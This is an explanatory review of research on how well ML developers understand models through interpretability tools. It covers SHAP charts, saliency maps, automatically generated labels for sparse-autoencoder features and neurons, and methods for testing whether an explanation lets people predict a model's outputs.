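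The design of the chart may cause some of the trouble. One of the notebook users asked how anyone could judge a feature's weight from a force plot, a SHAP chart that shows features as arrows pushing a prediction up or down. Collaris, Liang and Willemsen later ran two experiments with 546 participants, who were not necessarily developers. Participants seemed to do worse with force plots than with ordinary bar charts, whatever their skills and experience.

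### Do practitioners do better without ready-made charts?

Everyone in the 2020 study had charts, so it could not show whether the charts left people better or worse informed. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) added a group without an interpretability tool. Its 119 participants were data scientists, ML researchers, engineers and software developers, averaging about 40 months of ML practice. The census data was the same, including the ages set to 38, and participants answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model.

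| Group | Correct answers | Minutes on the questions | Hints used (of 5) | Mental effort (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interpretability tool | 59% | 19.7 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| GAM charts | 44% | 3.9 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| SHAP charts | 42% | 4.6 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Explanation Dashboard (interactive, Microsoft) | 41% | 3.3 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| What-If Tool (interactive, Google) | 42% | 4.6 | 3.5 | 4.7 |

Kaur and colleagues explain the result with bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. The researchers had hoped that interactive tools would make people think harder. Participants reported more effort, but they spent it navigating the tools and were no more accurate.

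In one question, participants saw a chart breaking down a model's prediction for one person, with the prediction itself cropped out, and had to work out what the model had predicted. The correct answer was a high income, because the positive contributions outweighed the negative ones. Someone settling for a "good enough" answer might glance at the chart and choose a low income because of the large negative bar for the intercept (the starting value before any feature counts). They might also rely on common sense and choose a low income because the person had never married.

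Every question had five options, two of them correct, so random guessing would score 40%. The four groups with tools scored between 41% and 44%, which is worse than the paper's headline of 17% lower accuracy suggests. These groups chose a plausible option 280 times out of 470, or 60%, which is also what guessing would produce, because three of the five options were plausible by design. This complicates the paper's interpretation of a preference for plausible answers as a sign that people were settling for good enough. They chose the plainly wrong option a little less often than chance (15% instead of 20%), so they were probably not all guessing. The short times suggest that they put in little work, but we can't tell from the answers whether they used sensible shortcuts or hardly tried.

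The comparison group also had more help than its name suggests. Its notebook contained code for ranking the features and a link to software for explaining single predictions. One of the hints contained the breakdown chart that the other groups saw from the start. Its members were also far more likely to read documentation and write their own code. So the experiment mostly compares people who were given finished charts with people who had to produce or ask for them. It is not evidence that practitioners would be better off with no explanations at all.

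This study partially replicates the 2020 findings with a new sample and a stronger design, but it shares a dataset, a lead researcher and two planted errors with the earlier work. The authors warn that a different task or set of questions could change the results.

### How an average hides subgroups

The most common chart of a whole model ranks its input features. The SHAP package ranks them by the average size of each feature's scores across everyone in the training data, ignoring whether each score is positive or negative. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten ML developers who had used interpretability tools, and all ten relied on such rankings somewhere in their work.

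A bar showing the average size of a feature's effect hides how much that effect varies from person to person. Suppose one feature moves everybody's score by 0.4, half of them up and half down, while another moves one person in ten by 4 and has no effect on anyone else. Both features get a bar of 0.4. A developer who assumes that the bar describes a typical person will greatly underestimate the second feature's effect on the people it affects and overestimate it for everyone else.

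Okeson and colleagues found a real example in the census data. Capital gain (profit from selling assets) ranked third by average importance, at 0.73, compared with 0.43 for weekly working hours. But capital gain was among the three most influential features for 20% of people, while working hours was for 34%. Capital loss ranked eighth by average, but a few extreme values gave it the second-largest range between highest and lowest scores. Those values might be real or data errors, and a developer who reads only the top of the ranking would have no reason to check.

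The team then showed seven of the ten developers the usual ranking, followed by three others based on the range, the range without outliers, and how often a feature was in a person's top three. After seeing all four, the developers were less sure they understood the model. One said the extra rankings had "broadened my confidence intervals on how important each feature is". Another traced the rankings' disagreement about capital gain to outliers. A third, working with medical data, found patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which was probably a missing or mistyped value.

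Most of this information had been available from the start in detailed plots of every feature's scores. The developers had not used it to question the simple ranking, which supports the view that practitioners overlook information as well as lacking it. The study shows that the additional rankings made developers more cautious, but not whether their beliefs became more accurate, because it did not score their answers. Another limitation is that all seven developers saw the rankings in the same order. Several doubted that they would have time for four rankings in a normal working week.

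Collaris and Weerts found that data scientists sometimes have trouble interpreting explanation techniques, according to *Data scientists don't always ask questions persistently enough*, an article in Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology. The article traces the problem to the term "feature importance".

### Does experience help?

Experience helps somewhat, but not reliably. In the 2020 survey, people who had worked with ML for longer read the charts more accurately and gave the model lower ratings for deployment. They were also less confident that the explanations and the model were reasonable. These last two correlations are weak (−0.17 and −0.27), though the paper calls them strong. One participant with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw nothing wrong in a chart with rearranged names.

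In the 2024 experiment, experience did not predict whether participants settled for a plausible answer. More experienced participants were less likely to fall for the wrong answer that a glance at the chart suggested, but experience explained only about 9% of the variation.

The two studies' results on confidence seem to conflict. In the 2020 study, people who felt they understood the charts tended to read them more accurately (a correlation of 0.49). In the 2024 study, people who were more confident in their answers tended to get fewer of them right (−0.25). One possible reason is that the 2020 questions were about what a chart showed, while the 2024 questions required conclusions about the data and the model. Another is that the 2024 correlation combines all five groups. The group without a tool was the most accurate and less confident than the rest, which could produce a negative correlation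 even if more confident people were more accurate within each group.

Technical training may encourage some errors. In *The Who in Explainable AI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) showed people with and without an AI background three robots crossing a field of boulders and lava. The robots took identical actions but explained them differently. One gave reasons in ordinary language, one only announced its actions, and one displayed numbers. Each number was the robot's estimate of how good an action would be, and the robot always took the action with the highest number.

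The numbers showed which action the robot preferred, but not why. Both groups trusted the numbers too much, and the group with an AI background was more inclined to do so. That group was made up of students, so the result may not apply to people with years of practice. The result does suggest that training can teach people to expect meaning in numbers as well as how to interpret them.

Experienced people may also use explanations mainly to confirm what they already think. *Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025) offers this as a possible interpretation of experienced users' skewed answers in surveys on explanation tools for developers. The tools were not designed for debugging.

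### Choosing models and finding bugs

Misreading a chart matters most if it leads to worse decisions. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested this in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* with 43 people who had some ML experience. Participants compared two models that were supposed to detect buses and trains in photos. One was trained on correct labels, and the other on photos in which cars, vans and trucks were labelled "bus or train", so it detected those vehicles instead. After studying 32 examples, participants judged which model was more likely to be right about each of 12 new photos.

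Some participants also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a prediction. People without maps chose correctly 68% of the time. Those shown a common type of map called SmoothGrad chose correctly 80% of the time if they saw the maps only while studying the examples, but 49% of the time if they also saw them during the test. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although the drop to 49% came close.

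The researchers designed artificial maps in which the difference between the two models' highlights always indicated the better model, but participants had to discover this themselves. With these maps available throughout, participants chose the better model 76% of the time, which was not significantly more often than with no maps.

In a second task, participants predicted whether blurring part of a photo would change a model's answer. Blurring never changed the answer if the model had found no bus or train in the original. Of the participants without saliency maps, 83% mentioned this pattern when describing the model, compared with 13% of those who saw real maps. The maps may have drawn attention to details of single images and away from the pattern across them. With only about six people per group, this result is tentative but worth following up, and the study could easily have missed a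 modest benefit from maps.

Simulations gave a similar result for finding bugs. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaced human participants with trained algorithms in a test involving a model that identifies dog breeds. An algorithm given only the model's prediction could detect incorrect labels, while algorithms given saliency maps were only 50–65% accurate. An algorithm's low accuracy is weak evidence about people, but it suggests that the maps contained little useful information about this bug.

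The most encouraging study is *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2022). The researchers gave 18 ML practitioners a model that classified ten species of birds, along with saliency maps, lists of the visual features the model relied on, and ways to search and compare them. They had chosen the training photos so that the model would learn to rely on the wrong features. For example, every training photo of a gila woodpecker contained a cactus, so the model recognised the species by the cactus.

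Two thirds of the practitioners identified bugs. On average, participants found 3.5 bugs and suitable fixes for them, and some experienced participants found as many as seven. The study had no comparison group without explanations, but the researchers had earlier interviewed practitioners who worked with few or none. Most of those practitioners had not checked their first guess about a bug, and the people with a variety of explanations were more likely to check theirs.

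Even so, wrong assumptions sent some participants after the wrong bugs:

- Some assumed that whatever the model had looked at in a correctly classified photo must be relevant to the species. They then dismissed the features in misclassified photos as irrelevant, which they often were not. A warning from the researchers was enough to make them reconsider.
- Some formed a theory from a handful of images and never checked it against others. One decided that the model was too dependent on colour, found images of several species that fitted, and stopped looking.
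- Many did not think to examine correct predictions at all unless the researchers prompted them. A woodpecker identified by its cactus counts as a success in the accuracy figures, so nothing drew their attention to it.

The explanations revealed the model's reliance on cacti to participants who browsed the list of features and wondered why a bird classifier would need plants or water. Better accuracy figures would not have revealed it if the test photos had also contained cacti. This is probably the strongest case for giving developers such tools, but it depends on developers noticing that the model's behavior differs from what they expected.

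### When a good model contradicts the developer

The same reaction could also do harm if developers reject an accurate model because its explanation looks wrong to them. Kevin Bauer and colleagues registered a trial, *No, this is not how it's supposed to be* (2025), to test this. Earlier experiments with lay people and real-estate experts by Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) had found that explanations can change people's mental models, and that these changes affect their behaviour in related areas. The new trial called for up to 200 professional developers, hired through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk.

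Each developer would build a model to predict apartment prices from 5,090 German listings. The plan divides them into four groups of 50:

| | Real feature names | Masked feature names |
|---|---|---|
| **SHAP charts and written explanations** | Can compare the model with their expectations | Cannot tell what the features are |
| **No explanation tool provided** | Have expectations, but no ready-made view of the model | Have neither |

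Developers rank the features by how much they expect each one to affect prices, both before they start and after they finish. The researchers then compare the accuracy of the finished models, how well developers expect their models to perform, and how far their rankings have shifted. If explanations lead developers to force a model to match their beliefs, the harm should appear mainly in the group that has both explanations and real feature names, because developers who see masked names have few beliefs to impose.

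The registry lists no results, and no paper seems to have reported any, so it is still unknown how often developers reject good models for this reason.

One limitation of the trial is that it measures models by their accuracy on data held back from training. If that data contains the same flaws as the training data, a model that exploits the flaws will score well, and a developer who corrects for them will appear to have made the model worse. For example, flattening the spike at age 38 would have reduced accuracy on census data with the same filled-in ages, but improved the model for people whose ages were real.

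## What goes wrong when internal features are labelled in ordinary language?

A fixed formula produces a SHAP chart, but a language model usually writes the label for an internal feature after reading some examples. Often only another language model checks the label.

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. Researchers often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to convert the list from one layer into a longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry in the longer list is an internal feature, and its value is the feature's activation. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used an autoencoder that converts 3,584 numbers from one layer of Gemma 2, an open Google model, into 16,384 features. Researchers who inspect features by hand typically manage about a hundred, so language models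 label the rest.

### How automatic labelling works

The procedure has three steps:

1. Researchers collect passages that activate the feature. Boggust and colleagues took them from Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels, and highlighted the tokens with high activations.
2. A language model, the explainer, reads the passages and describes what the highlighted parts have in common.
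3. A language model, the evaluator, uses the label to make guesses about the feature, and researchers score them against its real activations.

Boggust and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as both explainer and evaluator. They estimate that labelling the autoencoder features from every layer of GPT-2 this way would cost about $65.

Two kinds of score detect different labelling mistakes. For a generation score, the evaluator writes new text that fits the label, and researchers check whether that text activates the feature. One such score, clarity, is based on the chance that the new text activates the feature more than random text does. It runs from 0 (the new text does no better than random text) to 1 (the new text always activates the feature more).

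For a discrimination score, the evaluator reads a mixture of activating and random passages and decides which ones the label fits. The detection score is the balanced accuracy of these decisions:

detection = ½ × (share of activating passages accepted + share of random passages rejected)

Fuzzing is a stricter version, in which the evaluator judges only whether the highlighted tokens fit the label.

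Here is an invented example for the "p.m." feature, with 50 activating and 50 random passages:

| Label | New texts that activate the feature | Clarity | Activating passages accepted | Random passages accepted | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A time of day | 3 of 10 | 0.3 | 50 | 2 | 0.98 |
| "7 p.m." | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 |
| A time followed by "p.m." | 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 50 | 0 | 1.0 |

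The broad label scores poorly on clarity because the evaluator writes examples like "nine in the morning", which don't activate the feature. It scores well on detection because few random passages contain a time at all. Every example written from the narrow label activates the feature, but that label misses most of the passages that activate it.

A developer who sees only a high detection score therefore can't tell whether the label is too broad. Testing the label on passages containing "9 a.m." or "seven in the evening" would expose the problem. The critical survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats a label as a hypothesis to test on new activating passages and on "hard negatives" like these. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) introduced clarity as one of four complementary scores. They found that labelling methods relying on a single score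 often give incomplete or misleading labels.

### A structured language for labels

Boggust and colleagues think that ordinary language is part of the problem. The label "color" could mean the word itself, its various forms, or words like "red" and "blue". They examined thousands of features by hand and designed a notation, semantic regexes, that forces the explainer to choose:

| Component | What it fits | Example | Text that fits |
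|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | Exact text | `[:symbol color:]` | "color" |
| Lexeme | Any form of a word | `[:lexeme color:]` | "colors", "coloring" |
| Field | Words with a related meaning | `[:field color:]` | "red", "blue" |
| Context | Another component, but only within a topic | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | "a blue state" but not "blue skies" |

Components written side by side must appear in that order, so `[:lexeme color:][:field color:]` fits "the color blue". A vertical bar means "or". A question mark makes a component optional, so `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` fits both "a red rose" and "a daisy".

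The notation still doesn't specify some details, such as whether capital letters matter. `[:symbol fruit:]` may or may not cover "Fruit", and explainers made inconsistent assumptions about this.

Structured labels were shorter, with a median of 41 characters compared with 139 for the better of two ordinary-language methods. They were also more repeatable. Given different samples of passages for the same feature, the explainer produced the same structured label 33.6% of the time, but it never produced exactly the same label with the better ordinary-language method.

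Boggust and colleagues describe labels in their notation and labels in ordinary language as equally accurate, which seems a little generous. On GPT-2 features, the better ordinary-language method had a higher average on all six scores, including 0.86 against 0.81 for detection. Clarity was the only score on which the researchers could rule out, for all three sets of features, that the notation did more than 5% worse. But the explainer and evaluator had learned the notation from a short description and a few examples, so they may have used it less well than English.

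### What 24 AI experts did with the labels

The user study tested whether people form accurate mental models from these labels. The participants were 24 AI experts who all worked with language models at one company. Boggust and colleagues chose 12 varied features from the smallest version of GPT-2. Each feature had an ordinary-language label and a structured one, both with detection scores above 75%, and the researchers checked by hand that the labels were accurate. Most of the experts' mistakes should therefore come from the labels' wording rather than from false labels.

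Each expert saw six features, three with each kind of label. For every feature, they wrote three phrases that should activate it and one near miss that should not. This reverses the usual prediction test, in which people receive an input and predict the output. The experts produced 425 phrases and 143 near misses, which the researchers ran through GPT-2 and scored as follows:

score = highest activation among the three phrases − activation of the near miss

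If the three phrases produce activations of 40, 6 and 0, and the near miss produces 5, the score is 40 − 5 = 35. A large score means the expert could write something that strongly activates the feature and something that doesn't, while a score near zero or below means they could not tell the two apart.

Boggust and colleagues used the highest activation because the way a model splits text into tokens can spoil an otherwise good phrase. That choice makes the score lenient, since an expert with one good phrase and two failures can do as well as one with three good phrases. The score also doesn't measure how close the near miss was. Someone who wrote an unrelated sentence would score at least as well as someone who found a subtle exception, despite showing much less knowledge of where the feature stops responding.

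Experts did as well or better with structured labels on 9 of the 12 features, and substantially better with ordinary language on two. This is suggestive but not strong evidence that structured labels work better. If both kinds of label were equally likely to win on each feature, structured labels would win on nine or more about 7% of the time, and the nine here include any ties. Only about six experts saw each label for a given feature. Boggust and colleagues intended the study mainly to show how experts interpret labels, and the individual cases are probably more informative than the count.

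### How accurate labels misled experts

Loose wording caused the "p.m." mistake described earlier, in which an expert thought that any evening time would activate the feature. "Hours in the 'p.m.' format" can mean a way of writing the time or a part of the day. The structured label, `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`, shows the text that must appear, and every expert who saw it included "p.m." in their phrases.

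Extra detail in a label caused a different mistake. One feature responds to variants of the phrase "expected to". Its ordinary-language label included the claim that the phrase "is frequently used to indicate anticipation or prediction regarding future events or outcomes". An expert offered "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to" as a near miss, reasoning that the sentence does not anticipate anything, but it strongly activated the feature. The added detail accurately described how people use the phrase but was irrelevant to the feature. The structured label, `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`, left it out.

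For a feature that responds to a day of the week within a full sentence, the short label did worse than the ordinary-language one. Many experts who saw `[:field days of the week:]` wrote single words such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The ordinary-language label, "days of the week indicating specific events", led people to write longer phrases that worked better.

Neither label for that feature included the fact that mattered, that the day should be part of a sentence. The words "indicating specific events" helped because people who write about an event tend to write more. They are the same kind of detail as the remark about anticipation that misled the other expert. A reader can't tell from the label whether such a detail is a condition for activating the feature or just describes the passages the explainer happened to read.

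The explainer probably couldn't distinguish the phrase from prediction either. It was given only passages that activate the feature, and most sentences containing "expected to" are predictions of some kind. It would have needed an example that used the phrase without making a prediction to rule prediction out. Because the examples underspecified the feature, the explainer had to guess which of their shared properties mattered, and the expert relied on that guess.

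These experts were much closer to working developers than the lay people who misread SHAP charts, but they all came from one company, and the study used one small model from 2019. The researchers selected labels for their accuracy, which let them isolate the effect of wording. In practice, developers will also encounter false labels, so the study probably underestimates how often labels mislead people.

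### What labels leave out

A label may name the right concept but omit the conditions under which the feature stops responding to it. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested this with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. People write Serbian in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other, so Karne could change the alphabet without changing the words.

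Karne selected features of Gemma 3 27B that responded to both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose Neuronpedia labels described a topic or meaning. The table shows how often these features failed to respond to other versions of the same sentence, at an early layer and a late one:

| Version of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
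| Russian | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" responded to three of the four versions of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier, but not to the Serbian Cyrillic version. Someone using a "violent content" label to monitor a model could similarly miss violent content in another language, and the label would not indicate the gap.

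The gap between English and Serbian is probably smaller than it looks, because Karne chose features that already worked in English and Russian. The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets does not have this problem. However, Karne recorded activations only at the last token of each sentence and may have missed features that responded earlier. Another feature may also have taken over the same role.

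Labels can also fail to distinguish one feature from another. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reanalysed 722 features that experts had labelled by hand. The experts had used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. They had given the label "plural nouns" to 101 features at 18 locations in two models. On average, a reader who knows only the label is about as uncertain as someone choosing among seven features.

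The experts knew that their labels were incomplete. They added notes to 70 of the features, and 39 of these notes contained hedges such as "mostly" or "except". For features labelled "plural nouns", the notes included "algebra contexts" and "multiple languages". A developer who sees only the short label misses this information.

The figures may overstate how common shared labels are elsewhere, because most of the top labels in this collection concern singular and plural words. McCann argues that automatic labels should share wording at least as often, but did not test this. The repeatability results from Boggust and colleagues suggest otherwise, since their ordinary-language explainers rarely or never gave even the same feature exactly the same label twice. This inconsistency creates a different problem, because a reader might think that similar features have different functions. For example,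 two features that both responded to "Advertisement" were labelled "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers".

A poor label can also result from a poor feature. Kim and colleagues built a tool that uses labels from three language models to help researchers tell whether the problem is in the labelling or the feature. Sometimes the models miss a piece of spelling or a topic that the passages share, and a better label would help. In other cases the feature responds to passages with nothing in common, so no short label could be right.

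Kim and colleagues also describe pairs of features that split a concept arbitrarily. For example, one might respond to some mathematical terms and the other to the rest. "Mathematics" would seem a reasonable label for either, but someone who read it would expect both features to respond to "integral", when only one does.

### What a high score proves

A high score does not prove that a label is good. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia. In these tests, evaluators judged whether the marked tokens in a passage fitted the label. By Chen's reconstruction, passages that did not activate the feature had an average of 3.6 marks, compared with 1.9 for those that did.

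A simple rule that counted the marks and ignored the label achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the label. The rule relied on the number of marks in the non-activating passages, but a version without this information still reached 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

The language models were not necessarily counting marks, since removing the clue hardly changed the scores of the one Chen checked. The labels also contained useful information. In a separate test with ordinary stretches of text, another model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it was given the correct label, and 0.013 when it was given a different feature's label. But a developer can't judge a label from a fuzzing score of 0.84 without knowing what a rule that ignores the label would score.

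Boggust and colleagues used the same pattern of highlights in random and activating passages, so counting marks should not have worked in their tests.

High scores can also appear where a model has learned nothing. Chen cites work in which autoencoders scored similarly on randomly initialised and trained language models. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) discuss this as part of a wider problem in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. Their title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to show a dead salmon responding to pictures of people. A label for a feature in a random network may correctly predict which texts activate it, because texts contain patterns of their own, but this does not show that the network uses the labelled concept to make decisions.

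Researchers usually label a feature by what activates it, without testing how it affects the model's output. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined both activation and effect in Llama 3.1, an open Meta model. They had difficulty distinguishing features with similar themes. They could change the model's output by increasing a feature's activation, but the effect depended heavily on the layer, the size of the increase and the context. A developer who expects the model to talk about coffee when a "coffee" feature's activation is increased may therefore be right only in some settings.

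### Are single neurons easier to describe?

Researchers turned to autoencoders largely because a model's neurons, the individual units of its network, seemed too hard to describe. Many appeared to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single description of such a neuron tends to be a vague generalisation.

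Several studies in 2026 suggest that neurons are easier to understand than earlier work suggested. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that circuits can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B, an open Alibaba model, have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

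Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying on the exact percentage, which depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations researchers include. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. "The Titanic" would be a good label for its strong activations, but a developer who read that label would not expect the weak ones.

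According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

A companion paper in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested descriptions more directly. AI agents ran experiments on neurons in a newer Qwen model and wrote descriptions of them. A language model that read a description could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage. The comparison was with random text, though, so a description lost little accuracy by being too broad. More impressively, the descriptions made it possible to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.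 A vague description would be little help in writing such text. Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons with several unrelated roles.

Good labels for single neurons would not make a whole model easy to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to keep its predictions almost unchanged. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons for each token and the largest about 286,000, which would mean far too many labels for anyone to read. The group plans a separate study of labels.

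In work Anthropic published in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they used neurons to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

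Shone and Dunlap chose these neurons using automatic labels, the passages that activated each neuron most strongly, and a readout of what each neuron adds to the output. The readout can reveal what a label misses. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 adds the name "John" when the topic is either John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, or the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automatic label describes when the neuron activates but does not include "John", so a developer who read only the label would not learn that the neuron pushes the model towards that name.

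## How can one test whether someone can predict a model's outputs?

The usual test is to ask people to predict a model's outputs without the description, then with it. The same procedure works for charts, labels and written explanations:

1. Choose test inputs that the description does not explain individually, and record the model's output on each.
2. Ask each reader to predict the outputs without the description.
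3. Show the description.
4. Ask for predictions again, on the same inputs or on matched ones (different inputs of the same kind and difficulty).
5. Compare both sets of predictions with the model's outputs.

Using the same inputs twice rules out differences in difficulty, but readers may remember their first answers and repeat them. Using two matched sets of inputs avoids this, though one set may be easier than the other. Researchers can cancel out that difference by giving half the readers the sets in reverse order.

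### Forward and counterfactual simulation

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested how well 32 undergraduates could predict the outputs of two neural networks. All of them had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One network classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted incomes from census data.

In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. In one such test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and the true labels, then predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs without looking back at the examples. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the new inputs again.

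In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input and the model's output, and predicts the output for an altered version of the input. For example, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. The altered version began "A teary film" and had two other changes. According to one explanation, called an anchor, the model would almost always answer "positive" if a review contained the word "bittersweet". The altered review did not contain that word, so the anchor was consistent with either output. The model switched to "negative", and only 7 of 13 predictions made with the various explanations were correct.

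Forward tests cover more of the model's behaviour, but they also test memory. Some participants found it hard to remember what they had learned from the examples. A developer at work can usually look at the chart again, so a low score on a forward test may understate how useful the chart would be.

Only two of the five types of explanation clearly helped. LIME, which approximates the model near one input with a simple weighted sum, raised accuracy on the census data by 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9 points. Prototype explanations, which show a similar example, raised accuracy in counterfactual tests by 9.5 points. These results need some caution because the paper reports 20 comparisons, and about one in 20 would pass its significance threshold by chance. Participants' ratings of an explanation did not predict whether they would answer correctly, which is a good reason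 to test people instead of asking them whether an explanation helped.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) adapted counterfactual simulation to explanations that language models write. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader should expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The researchers used language models to write new questions for each explanation, and crowdworkers used the explanation to infer how the original model would answer them. Simulation precision is the share of these inferences that match the model's actual answers.

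### Choosing the test inputs

A test can reveal a gap in a description only if it includes inputs for which models that fit the description give different outputs. In the earlier income example, the two models that fitted the attribution of −10 gave middle-income applicants the same score. If every test applicant had a middle income, a reader with the wrong model in mind would predict every score correctly.

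The tester will not know every behaviour that fits a description. They can ask several people what they think the description implies, then choose inputs on which those people disagree.

Predicting the model's outputs on the test inputs should not require knowledge that the description was never meant to provide. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a model that explains why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. To predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a reader would also need to know the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight. A wrong prediction would therefore reveal little about the explanation. Mayne and colleagues used real records that differ from the original in at most two features, such as two patients who differ only in age and cholesterol level.

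A different problem is that explanations can do little to improve predictions on very easy inputs. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave 28 volunteers some questions that closely resembled the original one. Many volunteers could succeed by repeating the model's original answer.

### Why the target is the model's output

Readers must predict what the model will output, even when they think the model is wrong. Otherwise, the test measures their knowledge of the subject. The census model used by Hase and Bansal was correct for 83% of the people in its test data, so someone who knew everyone's true income but nothing about the model could have predicted about 83% of its outputs.

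Hase and Bansal prevented this by choosing inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them. For the counterfactual test, they also made sure that half of the alterations changed the output, so repeating the original answer would be right only half the time. These inputs are not typical, so someone who scores 70% on such a test would not necessarily predict 70% of the outputs they see at work.

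One can also ask people separately what the model will predict and what the right answer is. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) did this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, in experiments with 3,800 lay people. In the main design, participants guessed what price a model would predict for a New York apartment, saw its prediction, and then estimated the actual price.

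All participants saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but only some saw the model's formula, which had either two or eight features. In the first two experiments, people who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model best, while those who saw the eight-feature formula did worse than people who saw no formula.

Too much information is the likely cause of that result. Underspecification cannot explain it, because the formula determines the output. The people who predicted the model best were no better at correcting its mistakes, so whether someone knows where a model fails needs a separate test.

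### What else could raise the score?

People may improve because they have practised. To measure this, researchers should have a comparison group take the test twice without seeing the description. If readers with the description improve by 8 points and the comparison group improves by 5, the description accounts for only about 3.

Hase and Bansal had no such group. They attribute any improvement to the explanations. That claim seems too strong for the forward test, because participants also saw the 16 examples again. Chance can also produce an apparent improvement, because people who score unusually badly the first time tend to do better the next time, even if they have learned nothing. Random assignment deals with this problem because the effect should be the same in both groups.

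Researchers can avoid repeated testing by randomly assigning people to see the description or not, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with their formulas. This usually takes more participants, since some people are better at the task to begin with.

A description might also help by teaching readers about the subject or by making them think harder. To check for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. If the replacement helps just as much, the benefit does not come from information specific to the first model. Their predictors were language models, but the same check would work with developers. A tester could give some developers a SHAP chart from another model trained on the same data.

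Finally, the description may give away the answer. LIME explanations include the model's predicted probability, so a reader who has to predict the output for the explained input can simply look it up. The easiest solution is to test on other inputs. If that isn't possible, *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) offers a correction:

1. Give a predictor the explanation without the input. If the predictor still gets the output right, count the explanation as leaking.
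2. Calculate the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations.
3. Average the two gains, giving them equal weight.

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 30 points, while the other 20 lower it by 10. The ordinary gain is 22 points (0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 10), but the adjusted gain is only 10. A leaking explanation may still be good, but this kind of test is a poor way to measure its quality.

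### "Cannot tell" answers and confidence

Hase and Bansal required participants to predict the model's output for every input. If participants could skip inputs, they might score well on the few cases a description applied to, which would make the description look better than it was. But when people have to answer, the tester can't distinguish a guess from a false belief.

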